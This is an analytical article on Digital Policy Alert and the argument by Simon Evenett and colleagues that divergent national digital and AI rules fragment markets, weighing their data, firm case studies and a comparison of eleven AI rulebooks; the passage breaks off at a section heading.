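# Digital Policy Alert on regulatory fragmentation and the interoperability of AI rules

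## Simon Evenett, Digital Policy Alert and the move from trade barriers to digital rules

Digital Policy Alert is a free public database of the laws, regulations, court decisions and official guidance that governments apply to the digital economy, from privacy statutes to rules on artificial intelligence. The St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity Through Trade, a Swiss non-profit foundation, launched it in April 2021. The trade economist Simon Evenett and the people who run the database have used its records to argue that governments can split the global digital market into national and regional pieces when they write rules for data, online content or AI without regard to one another. They say this can happen even if every rule treats foreign and domestic companies alike. They want national rules that differ but work together, which they call interoperability, rather than a single world rulebook.

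### The tracker and the foundation behind it

Digital Policy Alert's *Our Story* lists Johannes Fritz as the tracker's managing director and the foundation's chief executive, and Tommaso Giardini as the tracker's associate director. When Giardini (2025) presented the project to a United Nations trade meeting in Geneva in *Introducing the Digital Policy Alert*, it covered the G20 group of large economies, the members of the European Union, Switzerland, six countries of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and eight African countries. The count of measures since January 2020 had just passed 10,000. By mid-2026, Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker* listed 12,806 policy or regulatory changes and 23,243 events.

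Those last two numbers differ because one policy change can include more than one event. Evenett and Fritz (2022) give an Australian example in *Emergent Digital Fragmentation*. The Treasury opened a consultation on licences for crypto-asset service providers on 21 March 2022 and closed it on 27 May, which counts as one policy change and two events. The staff work from official documents, link to them, and put each entry through a two-step review before publication. They also tag each entry by policy area, legal instrument, economic activity and branch of government. They follow a measure from its first proposal onwards, so any count of "changes" includes bills that may never pass.

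Evenett set up the St.Gallen Endowment in November 2020 with the University of St. Gallen and the Max Schmidheiny Foundation. In University of St.Gallen's *New Foundation created to take forward the work of the Global Trade* (2020), the university's rector acknowledged the Max Schmidheiny Foundation's "very generous support". The endowment now employs around 40 people. It also takes donations, and keeps donors' details confidential unless someone requests disclosure. Another source of income is licensing, and Global Trade Alert's *Commercial and Distribution Licensing Framework* (2026) sets terms for companies that want to build on data from the endowment's older tracker.

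The Hinrich Foundation, which promotes cross-border trade, acknowledges in *Why digital fragmentation is on the rise* that it co-sponsored the 2022 report. Its foreword to that report speaks of "rallying against increasing regulation in the digital domain". The foundation's involvement is a reason to judge the report's counts, which anyone can check by following the links, separately from the language around them, such as "regulatory overdrive".

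### Counting discrimination

Evenett is Professor of Geopolitics and Strategy at the Swiss business school IMD, according to IMD's *Simon J. Evenett*, and was previously a professor of international trade at St. Gallen. He became known in this field for Global Trade Alert, which he started in June 2009 and which is the sister project of Digital Policy Alert. It checked whether G20 leaders kept the promise they had made in November 2008, during the financial crisis, to abstain from protectionism.

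The project rests on the view that "protectionism thrives in a factual vacuum," as Evenett said when the foundation opened. Official monitors depend on what governments choose to tell them, and Evenett and Fritz write that some governments had withheld accurate information or pressured the monitors. An outside record built from public documents avoids this problem. It also lets trading partners hold a government to account and officials learn from what their peers have tried. Digital Policy Alert adopted the same reasoning. In 2022, no official body had a global mandate to track digital policy, and the last broad inventory was four years old.

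Global Trade Alert covers 61 kinds of policy instrument and assesses each measure by whether it changes how domestic firms fare relative to their foreign rivals. Evenett calls this test the Relative Treatment Standard. A higher import tariff counts as harmful and a lower one as liberalising. A subsidy to a local chipmaker also counts as harmful, even though it is not applied at the border, because it worsens the position of foreign competitors. The staff do not judge whether a measure is legal under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

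A government cannot escape this yardstick by swapping tariffs for something less visible. In *Protectionism, state discrimination, and international business*, Evenett found that by 2013 some 70 percent of the world's goods exports competed against trade distortions dating from the crisis. Evenett (2019), in *The pre-Trump build-up of trade discrimination*, counted more than 11,000 discriminatory measures before Donald Trump first took office, affecting over two-thirds of world goods trade. He was arguing against the common view that governments had resisted protectionism until the American tariffs of 2018.

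But a privacy law that binds every company equally does not change anyone's relative treatment, so if thirty countries passed thirty different laws of this kind, the Relative Treatment Standard would register no harm. Global Trade Alert also leaves out technical barriers to trade, meaning product standards and testing rules, which are the closest thing in goods trade to differing digital rules.

### What fragmentation and heterogeneity mean

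"Fragmentation" is an awkward word for trade economists, who already use it, without disapproval, for the division of a production process into stages located in different countries. In *The perils of unilateralism*, a summary of the 2022 report, Evenett and Fritz use "digital fragmentation" for the form and consequences of policies that decouple national markets from global ones or prevent firms from deploying data and digital technologies across borders. They start from a 2016 overview by William Drake, Vinton Cerf and Wolfgang Kleinwächter, which also listed technical and commercial causes of a splintering internet, but they concentrate on governments.

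In their definition, regulatory heterogeneity arises when some countries lack a law "widely regarded as necessary" for the digital domain, or when the provisions of a given class of law differ materially between countries. The first condition requires a judgement about which laws a country ought to have. A government that deliberately leaves an activity unregulated counts as divergent, as does one that regulates it in an unusual way. The United States had no comprehensive federal privacy statute in 2022, so it met the first condition without any comparison of provisions.

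Some policies split markets directly. In *Deterring Digital Trade Without Discrimination*, Evenett, Fritz and Giardini call these policies "fragmentary-by-design". Their examples are requirements to store data inside the country, local content requirements, and local sourcing conditions in government procurement. Such policies often discriminate against foreign companies, but they don't have to, since a data storage requirement can apply to domestic companies too.

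Ordinary rules can also differ without singling out foreigners, as deadlines for reporting a data breach do. EU law gives a company 72 hours after detection, and an American bill of 2021 would have given 24. Under recent proposals, a company would have six hours in India and would have to report "immediately" in Russia. All four are meant to get breaches reported quickly. A company active in all four markets could adopt the shortest deadline everywhere, so the differences take money and effort to handle without making compliance impossible. Contradictory rules would be harder to deal with.

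Heterogeneity and fragmentation are different things. Evenett and Fritz point out that if a group of countries all passed similar bans on sending data abroad, their laws would match but data still could not cross their borders. Fragmentation can therefore occur without heterogeneity. Evenett and Fritz have to establish in the rest of their argument whether heterogeneity is enough to produce fragmentation.

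### The 2022 report and its numbers

*Emergent Digital Fragmentation*, published in June 2022, was the first full statement of the case. Evenett and Fritz drew on what they describe as over 15,000 policy and regulatory developments. Of these, 13,472 came from Global Trade Alert and date back to November 2008, while 1,731 came from Digital Policy Alert and date back to January 2020. So almost nine-tenths of the evidence consists of tariff changes, subsidies, procurement preferences and similar measures affecting a digital economy defined broadly enough to include lithium, rare earths, computer monitors and semiconductors.

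| Headline figure | What Evenett and Fritz counted | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,731 legal and regulatory steps | Digital measures announced or implemented since January 2020 | Regulatory activity |
| 71 rising to 217 | New digital measures in the first quarters of 2020 and 2022 | Regulatory activity |
| A third of trade | Share of trade in digital-economy goods facing a market access barrier on 1 June 2022 | Discrimination |
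| Twice the discrimination | Harmful measures per liberalising measure in force at the end of 2019 | Discrimination, apparently with subsidies included |

Of the 1,731 measures, 55 percent were in force and almost 42 percent were still proposals. Data governance was by far the largest group, with 632. These figures measure how active governments were, not whether their rules were drifting apart, since a government that copies its neighbour's privacy law adds one to the count, as does a government that writes its own. Evenett and Fritz concede that the numbers refer to "the quantum of intervention" and do not "immediately speak to the matter of fragmentation". They regard activity as a precondition for fragmentation, which is a reasonable claim but much weaker than saying that activity is evidence of it.

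The rise from 71 to 217 is also an imperfect measure of activity. Recorded activity peaked in the second quarter of 2021, although the executive summary presents the rise as acceleration. Evenett and Fritz put the pace at about four new measures a day during 2021 and two a day afterwards, with reporting for the latest months incomplete. The comparison also begins more than a year before the tracker's launch, and staff were still filling gaps in the early record, so some of the increase may come from better coverage of recent events.

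The figures on discrimination come closer to measuring market-splitting, but they have little to do with digital rules. The "third of trade" is 32.9 percent of trade in goods, and import tariff increases make up 46 percent of the trade and investment barriers in the digital dataset. These are obstacles to shipping telephones and computer parts. The share for world goods trade was "comparable", so on this measure digital goods fared about the same as goods in general.

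The "twice the discrimination" claim is the weakest of the four. At the end of 2019 the dataset held 5,857 harmful measures in force against 1,576 liberalising ones, a ratio of 3.7, compared with 1.7 across all of Global Trade Alert. Evenett and Fritz describe the 5,857 as unrelated to subsidies, but elsewhere in the report they find only 2,517 harmful non-subsidy measures for the whole period from 2008 to 2022, so the larger figure must include subsidies. By their own account, subsidies do not strictly speaking fragment markets. Without subsidies, the dataset has 2,517 harmful measures against just over 2,600 liberalising ones. The 1.7 ratio for trade in general would also have to be recalculated without subsidies before anyone could say that digital sectors face more barriers than others.

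Evenett and Fritz do link subsidies to fragmentation. Among the 20 digital sectors with the most subsidies, they find that the more subsidies a sector received, the smaller the share of its discriminatory measures that were not subsidies (a correlation of −0.68). They infer that governments use subsidies and barriers as substitutes, so spending cuts after the pandemic would bring new barriers. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, though, because adding subsidies lowers the share of barriers even when the number of barriers stays the same.

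The report's best evidence of actual differences between rules is a comparison of 13 recent data protection regimes, five of them from American states. Evenett and Fritz checked each against a list of 28 regulatory tools, such as a user's right to have data deleted or a firm's duty to appoint a compliance officer. The EU regime used 23 of the tools and Connecticut's used seven. All 13 gave users rights to see and delete their data, and all required opt-in consent for at least some kinds of data. Seven limited transfers abroad, but only two required local storage. In this sample, differences were common and rules that were fragmentary by design were rare, which is the situation the new argument is about. Because the comparison covers a single moment, it cannot support the summary's claim that heterogeneity "is growing".

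### Trade harm without a culprit

Evenett and Fritz describe, with approval, the established way trade analysts judge a regulation. Analysts accept that governments may regulate, then ask whether the rule treats domestic and foreign firms equally, whether officials apply it transparently and predictably, and whether everyone gets the same due process. If a provision discriminates, they look for a less restrictive way to reach the same goal. Analysts can do all this by examining one country's rule alone, and they treat a rule that passes as acceptable.

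In their 2022 report, Evenett and Fritz also consider how far a country's rule departs from international practice, which can't be judged by reading that rule alone. They treat this distance as a dimension of risk, alongside compliance cost and discrimination, and expect the most fragmentation from rules that score badly on all three. Because the dimensions are separate, a rule can add to the risk without being discriminatory. Evenett, Fritz and Giardini made this possibility the central claim of their 2023 essay, arguing that differences between rules can deter digital trade by themselves.

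Trade negotiators will already be familiar with the idea that differences between rules can impede trade. The WTO has long had an agreement on technical barriers because differing product standards get in the way of commerce, and Evenett and Fritz cite its committee work as a model. But the idea is a considerable change from Evenett's earlier method. Each harmful entry in Global Trade Alert identifies a government that put foreign competitors at a disadvantage. With heterogeneity there may be no such government, because laws that are each defensible can together burden a firm that has to obey all of them.

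The claim needs evidence about firms, but the 2022 report has little. Evenett and Fritz cite a 2021 survey by Japan's external trade organisation in which about 35 percent of Japanese companies operating in Western Europe already used digital technologies there, against 48 percent in North America. They wonder whether European regulation held the companies back. The survey asked which policies the companies were "interested" in, not whether regulation had held them back, and 45.5 percent of those answering for Europe chose "nothing in particular". The report also reprints remarks by executives, most of them worried about a splintering internet. Josh Kalmer, then head of public policy at the video-call company Zoom, was less worried, saying in 2020 that even losing access to certain markets would be "an incremental pain in the neck, not a catastrophic one".

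## Whether differing rules drive firms out of markets

In their 2023 essay, Evenett and colleagues explain how differences between even-handed rules could reduce trade. Many digital businesses make a profit only at large scale, so they sell in many countries and face many sets of rules. Each difference between those rules costs money to handle. Digital businesses can also leave a country more cheaply than a manufacturer with a factory there. If this is right, some firms will leave, or never enter, markets where they would have done business had the rules matched.

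Fritz and Giardini later applied the argument to AI in an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. They expect small firms to suffer most because they have the least money for compliance. The large firms that can afford to operate everywhere then face fewer competitors, and when a country loses AI suppliers, its other industries lose a technology they could have used. Fritz and Giardini blame the lack of coordination and do not claim that AI regulation in itself stifles innovation.

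Evenett and colleagues give no evidence for the premise that firms can easily leave a market. It is plausible that the act of leaving is easy, because a company can block a country's users by changing a setting. But the company also gives up the revenue from those users, which is substantial in a market the size of the EU. And if leaving is easy, returning probably is too, so the premise predicts late launches and temporary absences at least as much as permanent exits.

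### How foreign rules cost a firm money

The most direct cost of differing rules is compliance. A firm that moves personal data across borders must follow the rules of each country where it operates, and a platform that hosts users' posts must moderate different content in different places.

Evenett and colleagues also describe rules that threaten how firms earn money. Competition law has capped app stores' commissions on in-app payments. Data protection and competition rules both hinder targeted advertising. In India, VPN providers announced that they would shut down their servers because of new cybersecurity rules.

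Legal uncertainty also puts pressure on firms. In its 2020 Schrems II ruling, the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Meta warned that it might leave Europe, and Microsoft began building an "EU Data Boundary" for its European cloud customers. Authorities and courts in Austria and Germany later applied EU data protection law to websites that used Google's analytics tool and fonts.

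The examples of threatened business models don't fit the argument well. A cap on commissions hurts an app store in the country that imposes it, whatever other countries do. If every country imposed the same cap, the rules would be aligned, but the app store would be worse off because it couldn't charge its old rate anywhere. Schrems II fits much better, because the problem was a conflict between European privacy law and American surveillance law. Even so, Meta stayed in Europe, and the EU approved a new arrangement with the United States in 2023.

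### An invented example

In this example with invented figures, two firms sell a similar service in a foreign market, and each earns a margin of 20 percent before compliance costs. Meeting that market's separate rules costs each firm 0.5 million. If the regulator recognises the testing and paperwork a firm has already done elsewhere, the cost falls to 0.1 million.

| In millions | Large firm | Small firm |
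|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the market | 100 | 2 |
| Profit before compliance | 20 | 0.4 |
| Profit if the firm starts from scratch | 19.5 | −0.1 |
| Profit if the regulator recognises earlier work | 19.9 | 0.3 |

The small firm leaves in the first case and stays in the second. More generally, a firm with margin $m$ and fixed compliance cost $F$ breaks even at revenue $F/m$. The break-even revenue is 2.5 million when the firm starts from scratch and 0.5 million with recognition, so every firm with revenue between those two figures stays in the market only with recognition.

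The result depends on the cost being fixed. If compliance cost 5 percent of revenue instead, both firms would keep a margin of 15 percent and neither would leave. The difference between the two cases also barely affects the large firm. If exits work this way, small firms should be the ones that leave, but the authors' best-known cases involve Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Apple.

### The cost of a rule and the cost of a difference

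A firm that complains about the cost of regulation abroad may be complaining about two things. One is having to meet a rule at all, and the other is having to meet several different ones. Only the second is a cost of divergence:

$$D = C(\text{n different rules}) - C(\text{n aligned rules of equal strictness})$$

Suppose the small firm in the example wants to sell in ten such countries. Complying with ten separate rulebooks from scratch would cost it 5 million. If the rulebooks were aligned, it would pay 0.5 million for the first and 0.1 million for each of the other nine, or 1.4 million in total. Divergence therefore costs the firm 3.6 million. Governments can save it that sum by coordinating, but to reduce the remaining 1.4 million they would have to relax the rules or simplify the paperwork.

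The words "of equal strictness" matter because a missing law also counts as heterogeneity. If a country without a law adopted its neighbours' law, heterogeneity would fall, but a firm's costs would rise because it would have to comply there too.

The 2023 essay's account of compliance costs gives only two percentages, both from the UK government's January 2022 impact assessment of the Online Safety Bill. They are 7.5 percent of turnover for the platforms with the highest reach and risk, and 1.9 percent for others. The government's consultants had interviewed 30 organisations, and those that expected to need more content moderation put the extra cost at between 1 and 15 percent of turnover. The government treated 7.5 percent as the midpoint, though the actual midpoint is 8, and applied it to the top category of platforms, which would have had to address content that was legal but harmful to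 adults. It set the figure for other platforms at about a quarter of that, after estimating how much of the content that four large social networks acted against was illegal. It expected most platforms to need no extra moderation.

Both percentages reflect the burden of one country's rule. According to the UK government's *Online Safety Act enactment impact assessment* of October 2024, the final law also dropped the duties on legal but harmful content for adults, which had distinguished the 7.5 percent group.

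Evenett and colleagues then ask what would happen if several jurisdictions followed the UK's example. If they followed it closely, their rules would be aligned, and a platform could use the moderators and software it had paid for in Britain to do some of the work elsewhere. Even without such savings, a firm that pays 7.5 percent of its turnover in each country pays 7.5 percent of its total turnover. The figures also show the largest platforms paying the higher rate, so they do little to support the essay's next claim, that only large firms may be able to afford compliance.

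The 2022 assessment addresses divergence in one passage, which cites evidence from platforms suggesting that the cost of risk assessments would depend partly on how well British expectations matched those of other laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act. The government did not estimate the size of this effect.

### Attempts to measure the cost of divergence

People often confuse the two costs. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce warns of a "patchwork" of state AI laws, noting that legislators introduced over 1,100 AI bills in 2025. But in discussing the patchwork's economic toll, he presents an analysis of what comprehensive AI rules would cost if they applied nationwide. A single national standard would end the patchwork, so this analysis does not measure the cost of differing rules.

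*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act alone could account for up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. It adds that other countries' laws will raise that share, but doesn't say by how much. The paper mainly argues that companies will have to automate compliance. If they can, entering another country should cost less, and a firm should need less revenue to stay there.

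Studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also estimate the cost of a single rule, but they support the premise about small firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews estimates that the GDPR cut technology firms' profits by 2.1 percent and raised production costs by 0.1 to 0.6 percent. These average effects are modest, but the more robust finding was that the costs fell on small firms while large ones benefited from the resulting market concentration.

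The most careful work on inconsistency itself concerns a single country. Several US federal agencies often regulate the same subject, and Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, measured what this costs companies. They used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, into 100 topics, and calculated how widely each topic was spread across agencies. They then weighted the topics by the space each company gave them in its annual report. In the 2022 working paper of the same title, Kalmenovitz and colleagues separated fragmentation from the quantity of regulation by controlling for the number of words the Register devoted to each topic and comparing companies within the same industry and year.

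Companies that faced more fragmentation had higher costs, lower productivity and profits, and slower growth. Fewer new firms entered the affected industries, and small firms were more likely to leave. The effects were weaker where agencies wrote documents jointly, which suggests that inconsistent demands do more harm than repeated ones. These findings are good evidence for the mechanism Evenett and colleagues describe, but weaker evidence of how often firms would leave a country, because a company can drop a foreign market and keep the rest of its business, while an American company can't opt out of one federal agency.

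For AI rules, *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for a common compliance framework in Canada, comes closest to measuring duplicated work. It draws on 15 public and private organisations that assessed their AI systems separately for an average of four Canadian jurisdictions. Assessing each system took 12 to 16 weeks and produced three to five sets of documents, with 60 to 70 percent of their content overlapping. If an organisation had to write the overlapping part only once, four sets would take roughly the work of two. The sample is small and the paper uses the figures as the baseline for its own product, so they are only a rough guide to how much of the work is repeated.

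Trade economists have studied how differing rules relate to whole countries' exports. OECD's *Services Trade Restrictiveness Index (STRI)*, a 2016 paper, scores each pair of countries by the share of measures on which their regulation differs. A score 0.05 points lower was associated with 2.5 percent more services exports, and the effect was larger where the countries had fewer trade restrictions, as Evenett and colleagues would expect. The paper covers services of all kinds and is a decade old.

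Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2026), in *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club*, studied the EU's decisions to recognise other countries' data protection as adequate, which lets personal data flow there freely. Recognition raised digital trade between the EU and those countries by 7 to 9 percent compared with other trade. The gain is worthwhile, but its size implies that most digital trade had survived without recognition.

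Simulations give larger numbers but again don't separate the effect of differing rules from the effect of strict ones. *Economic implications of data regulation*, a 2025 OECD report with the WTO, estimates that world GDP would grow by 1.77 percent if all countries adopted open data rules with safeguards. In that scenario, many countries change how strict their rules are as well as how well they match. If every country instead scrapped its rules on data flows, alignment would be complete, but the report estimates that GDP would fall because the loss of trust would outweigh the savings. It estimates that splitting the world into blocs would reduce GDP by 0.94 percent.

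*When Digital Trade Meets Regulatory Distance* (2026) properly estimates the effect of the gap between two countries' digital rules by holding their combined restrictiveness constant, but it studies the effect on the carbon intensity of exports. None of these studies counts AI firms that left a national market because its AI rules differed from those elsewhere.

### Meta, OpenAI and Apple

Fritz and Giardini point to Meta, OpenAI and Apple as signs that the AI market is already splitting. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023, in India in June 2024 and in the UK that October. The assistant reached the EU in March 2025, when Meta complained of Europe's "complex regulatory system" (Euronews, 2025).

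The rule at issue was the GDPR. Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, according to the regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI*. The regulator raised concerns, and Meta paused the training in June. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would go ahead and give users a form to object, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta to use public posts, AI interactions to train models in EU* (2025).

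Meta's assistant reached the EU a year and a half after its American launch, and much of the delay came from one strict law, the GDPR. If every country had applied that law as Ireland did, Meta would presumably have had to wait everywhere. Legal uncertainty also contributed. Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, yet the assistant arrived there five months sooner than in the EU, so how regulators applied the law mattered as much as its wording.

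Meta has kept launching AI products in the EU. Its personal agent Muse arrived there in December 2026, again after the United States and Canada (Vegvari, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*, 2026). Regulation can also make room for other suppliers. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival AI chatbots while it investigated the company (Digital Journal, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026).

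Fritz and Giardini write that OpenAI "fully exited China in 2024", but OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in mainland China. In mid-2024 it began blocking developers there from using its models through its API, saying it did not support the country. Rivalry between the United States and China is a more likely motive than the cost of meeting Chinese AI rules. China still had advanced AI. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, describes the Chinese model DeepSeek as exceptionally effective and says its success made China less interested in regulatory cooperation.

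Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese App Store in 2023, as China brought in new rules for such services. The apps' developers lost access to the Chinese market, while Apple stayed. This case best matches the invented example, since an app developer may well be too small to obtain a separate Chinese approval. But China's rules would have had this effect whatever other countries required, unless China had accepted approvals from abroad.

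Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features in Europe because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that applies only to a few very large companies. Fritz and Giardini took this to mean that Apple "will not bring its AI to Europe". Apple released the features on European iPhones in spring 2025.

Both European cases were delays, and there is broader evidence of delays too. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) covers research on late launches of language models. An opinion piece from the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi non-profit, cites a survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays and a third had removed features to comply. Late or reduced products harm users, but much less than losing a supplier would.

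### Whether divergence defeats the regulators' own aims

Fritz and Giardini also argue that uncoordinated rules can undermine their own purposes. One example is the duty to report an AI incident, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Governments want early warning so that someone can limit the damage, but they differ on how soon a firm must report, what it must say and whom it must tell. Brazil and the EU are also adding AI reports to those that cybersecurity and data protection laws already require. A firm may therefore have to write several notices in each market during an incident, when it should be fixing the fault.

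Paperwork could plausibly delay mitigation at a small firm, where the same few people write the notices and repair the system. A large company has lawyers to write the notices and engineers to make the repairs. Much of the duplicate reporting also arises within a single country, and a government could remove it with a shared form, without consulting anyone abroad. Fritz and Giardini do not measure how much the paperwork delays mitigation.

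Their other example is the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Governments often impose it only in specific settings, such as high-risk systems or deepfakes, and few users know which settings their law covers. People who are used to labels may assume that anything unlabelled comes from a human. Someone who reads and watches material from several countries, each with its own labelling rules, has even less basis for judging whether unlabelled material does.

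The first half of this worry is about narrow rules, and it would remain even if every country adopted the same one. Only the confusion of the international audience comes from differences between countries' rules. Fritz and Giardini cite no test of either effect on users.

### The Brussels effect

Firms can also deal with differing rules by meeting the strictest large market's standard everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the EU's success in spreading its standards. Crum distinguishes a de facto version, in which companies apply EU standards worldwide, from a de jure version, in which other governments copy EU law. The GDPR produced both. Apple and Google adopted its standards globally, while California and Brazil drew on it for their own privacy laws.

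If this happened with AI, complying with different countries' rules would cost a firm no more than applying the strictest rule everywhere. Breach-reporting deadlines already work this way.

Evenett and colleagues could reply that many AI rules can't be ranked from lax to strict. Fritz and Giardini note that, to promote fairness, China requires AI providers to moderate content while the EU requires human oversight. Meeting one requirement thoroughly doesn't help a firm meet the other. Exceeding the standard at home also doesn't satisfy a foreign authority that requires its own forms and filings.

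The Brussels effect also depends on firms finding it too expensive to run a separate version of a product for the EU. Meta and Apple could afford to do so, since they held AI features back in Europe for months after launching them elsewhere. Crum gives other reasons to doubt that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success. Much of the Act sets out procedures and leaves the substance open, which gives other countries less to copy, and the American government has been pushing back against EU digital rules. *AI regulation*, a 2025 law article, similarly predicts that neither the EU nor the United States will manage to impose its AI rules on the world, because other countries have too much at stake, and that the likely result is fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation.

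Even where the Brussels effect works, it suits large firms best. A company with 100 million in revenue can build to the strictest standard and sell the same product everywhere, but one with 2 million may be unable to afford that standard and would do better to stay in markets with looser rules.

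## How far AI rules differ: the comparison of eleven rulebooks

The cost of divergence depends on how much rules differ. In *The Anatomy of AI Rules*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) compared eleven AI rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. They found that governments share broad aims but give them different weight and pursue them through different kinds of requirement. Even where two governments impose the same requirement, the details differ.

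### From legal text to numbers

The eleven rulebooks that Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024) list in *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* differed greatly in legal force. Only four of them, from China and the EU, bound companies or were about to. China had three regulations in force, on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis" (media that software has generated or altered). The EU had just published its AI Act, which was to take effect in stages. The US government had adopted the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, President Biden's executive order on AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but none of the three directly obliged companies to do anything. The remaining four texts were bills, one each from Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea.

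Laws often use different names for the same duty, so the staff first wrote a common vocabulary. Fritz and Giardini (2024) explain in *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* that each provision is labelled by what it does, whatever the law calls it. The labels cover both the companies a rule applies to and what they have to do. According to Fritz and Giardini (2024) in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, the staff then tagged every provision in each text, paragraph by paragraph. Finally, they assigned each regulatory requirement to one of five AI principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

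The AI Act, for example, requires providers to mark synthetic images in a machine-readable format, and China's deep synthesis regulation requires them to label such images. Both provisions count as watermarking, which falls under transparency.

CLaiRK, Digital Policy Alert's online tool for reading AI rules, uses the same tags. Users can pick a tag to highlight the relevant passages, or have the software find the corresponding passages in another rulebook and mark the differences. A chatbot uses the legal texts to answer questions and cites them. Users can therefore check the coding against the wording of a law, although most of the collection requires registration. Digital Policy Alert's *Explore Clairk's document collection* lists 12 public documents and 785 that require registration.

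Governments adopted the OECD principles in May 2019, and OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* describes them as "practical and flexible enough to stand the test of time". They ask that AI should:

- promote inclusive growth and well-being
- respect human rights, including fairness and privacy
- be transparent and explainable
- be robust, secure and safe
- have people or organisations who are accountable for it

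By 2024, 47 governments had endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which makes the principles a convenient way to organize a comparison of the eleven rulebooks. China, one of the seven jurisdictions compared, had not endorsed them, although it had backed a set of G20 principles drawn from them.

### Different priorities

Accountability makes up over 40 percent of the EU's requirements and over 30 percent of those in the United States. China devotes over 30 percent of its requirements to fairness, more than any other jurisdiction. Safety accounts for about 20 percent everywhere. Transparency accounts for about a quarter of the requirements in Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea, 15 percent in China and the EU, and under 10 percent in the United States. Inclusive growth comes last overall, and its largest share, in the United States, is only slightly more than 10 percent.

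These percentages are a poor guide to what a government cares about most, because rules that need more text get more tags. The AI Act bans social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse for it) in a single item on a list of prohibitions. Its duties on risk management, record-keeping and documentation take up many articles, even though a ban is stricter than a duty to keep records.

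### Different means

Governments also draw on different branches of law. In *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) sort the requirements into ten policy areas. Over half fall under two of them: regulatory compliance and transparency, and design and testing standards. The rest come from areas such as consumer protection, data governance, content moderation, competition, intellectual property and labour law. Governments use six of the ten areas to pursue fairness, six to pursue safety and only three to pursue transparency.

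AI rules span policy areas that are often run by different authorities, so a company may deal with a data protection regulator about its training data and a consumer agency about its marketing. Fritz and Giardini compare this situation with the long dispute over cross-border data transfers, and argue that AI could be worse because governments can diverge within every policy area involved.

Digital Policy Alert identified 74 different requirements in the eleven rulebooks. The seven jurisdictions applied them a total of 744 times. Only three requirements appear in all seven: data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. Over a third appear in only one or two.

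### Different details

Governments that share a requirement can still demand different things to meet it. On data protection, some give people rights over their data, while others concentrate on keeping data secure. On non-discrimination, some let people contest a discriminatory decision, while others ban discriminatory systems.

The differences are clearest in the transparency rules because Giardini and colleagues compare these provision by provision. All eleven rulebooks call for some public information on how AI systems work. Brazil's bill covers every AI system but gives little detail on what must be disclosed. The EU's rules cover only general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems (those used in sensitive settings such as hiring or policing), but they list exactly what companies must disclose and require them to enter it in a public register.

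Governments also disagree about when people must be told that they are dealing with AI. China requires a notice for recommendation algorithms. South Korea's bill requires one for high-risk systems, and Brazil's requires one for any system that interacts with people. Biden's executive order required only government agencies to give notice.

Most of these differences would give a company extra work but still let it comply with all the rules. It can put a visible label on an image for China and a machine-readable mark in the same file for the EU. It can write a long technical disclosure for the EU and a short one for Brazil. None of the transparency examples involves one country forbidding what another demands. The difficulty is the number of separate tasks, and whether there are enough of them to keep the company out of a market is again a question about costs.

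Giardini and colleagues also see some value in the variety. A government drafting a right to information could combine Brazil's list of what users may ask for, South Korea's procedure for asking, and the EU's exceptions.

### China and the EU on fairness

Fritz and Giardini use China and the EU to show all three kinds of divergence. China devotes over 30 percent of its requirements to fairness, compared with 15 percent in the EU. Both require data protection and non-discrimination for fairness, but China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight.

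China and the EU also mean different things by non-discrimination. China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory output, and providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination between customers. The EU bans social scoring and requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against bias in their training data and keep monitoring the risk of discrimination.

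A company offering a chatbot in China and a hiring tool in the EU would therefore have little compliance work in common, even though both products are subject to a "non-discrimination" duty. But much of that difference arises because the products are different. If the company sold the same chatbot in both places, most of the EU's high-risk duties would not apply to it. To find out how far the rules diverge for a given product, one would have to compare what both rulebooks require of it, not just count requirements.

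The content moderation gap also depends on which laws the study covered. The EU regulates online content mainly through the Digital Services Act, which CLaiRK files in a separate library from the AI rulebooks. The comparison therefore leaves out content duties that platforms have in the EU, which partly explains the gap. Existing law matters for both the EU and China, which built their AI rules on earlier frameworks, including those for personal data, according to *Preparing for compliance* from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

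The word "fairness" is also a problem. The OECD called the principle "Human-centred values and fairness" until its 2024 revision, which, as Digital Policy Alert reports, renamed it "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The principle had always covered more than equal treatment, which helps explain why content moderation was placed under it. But China's generative AI rules also require output to uphold "core socialist values". A tag for content moderation can't distinguish a rule against ethnic hatred from a rule against political dissent, and few people outside China would call the second one fairness. The 30 percent figure may therefore reflect how the rules were classified as much as Chinese priorities.

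### What the 744 counts

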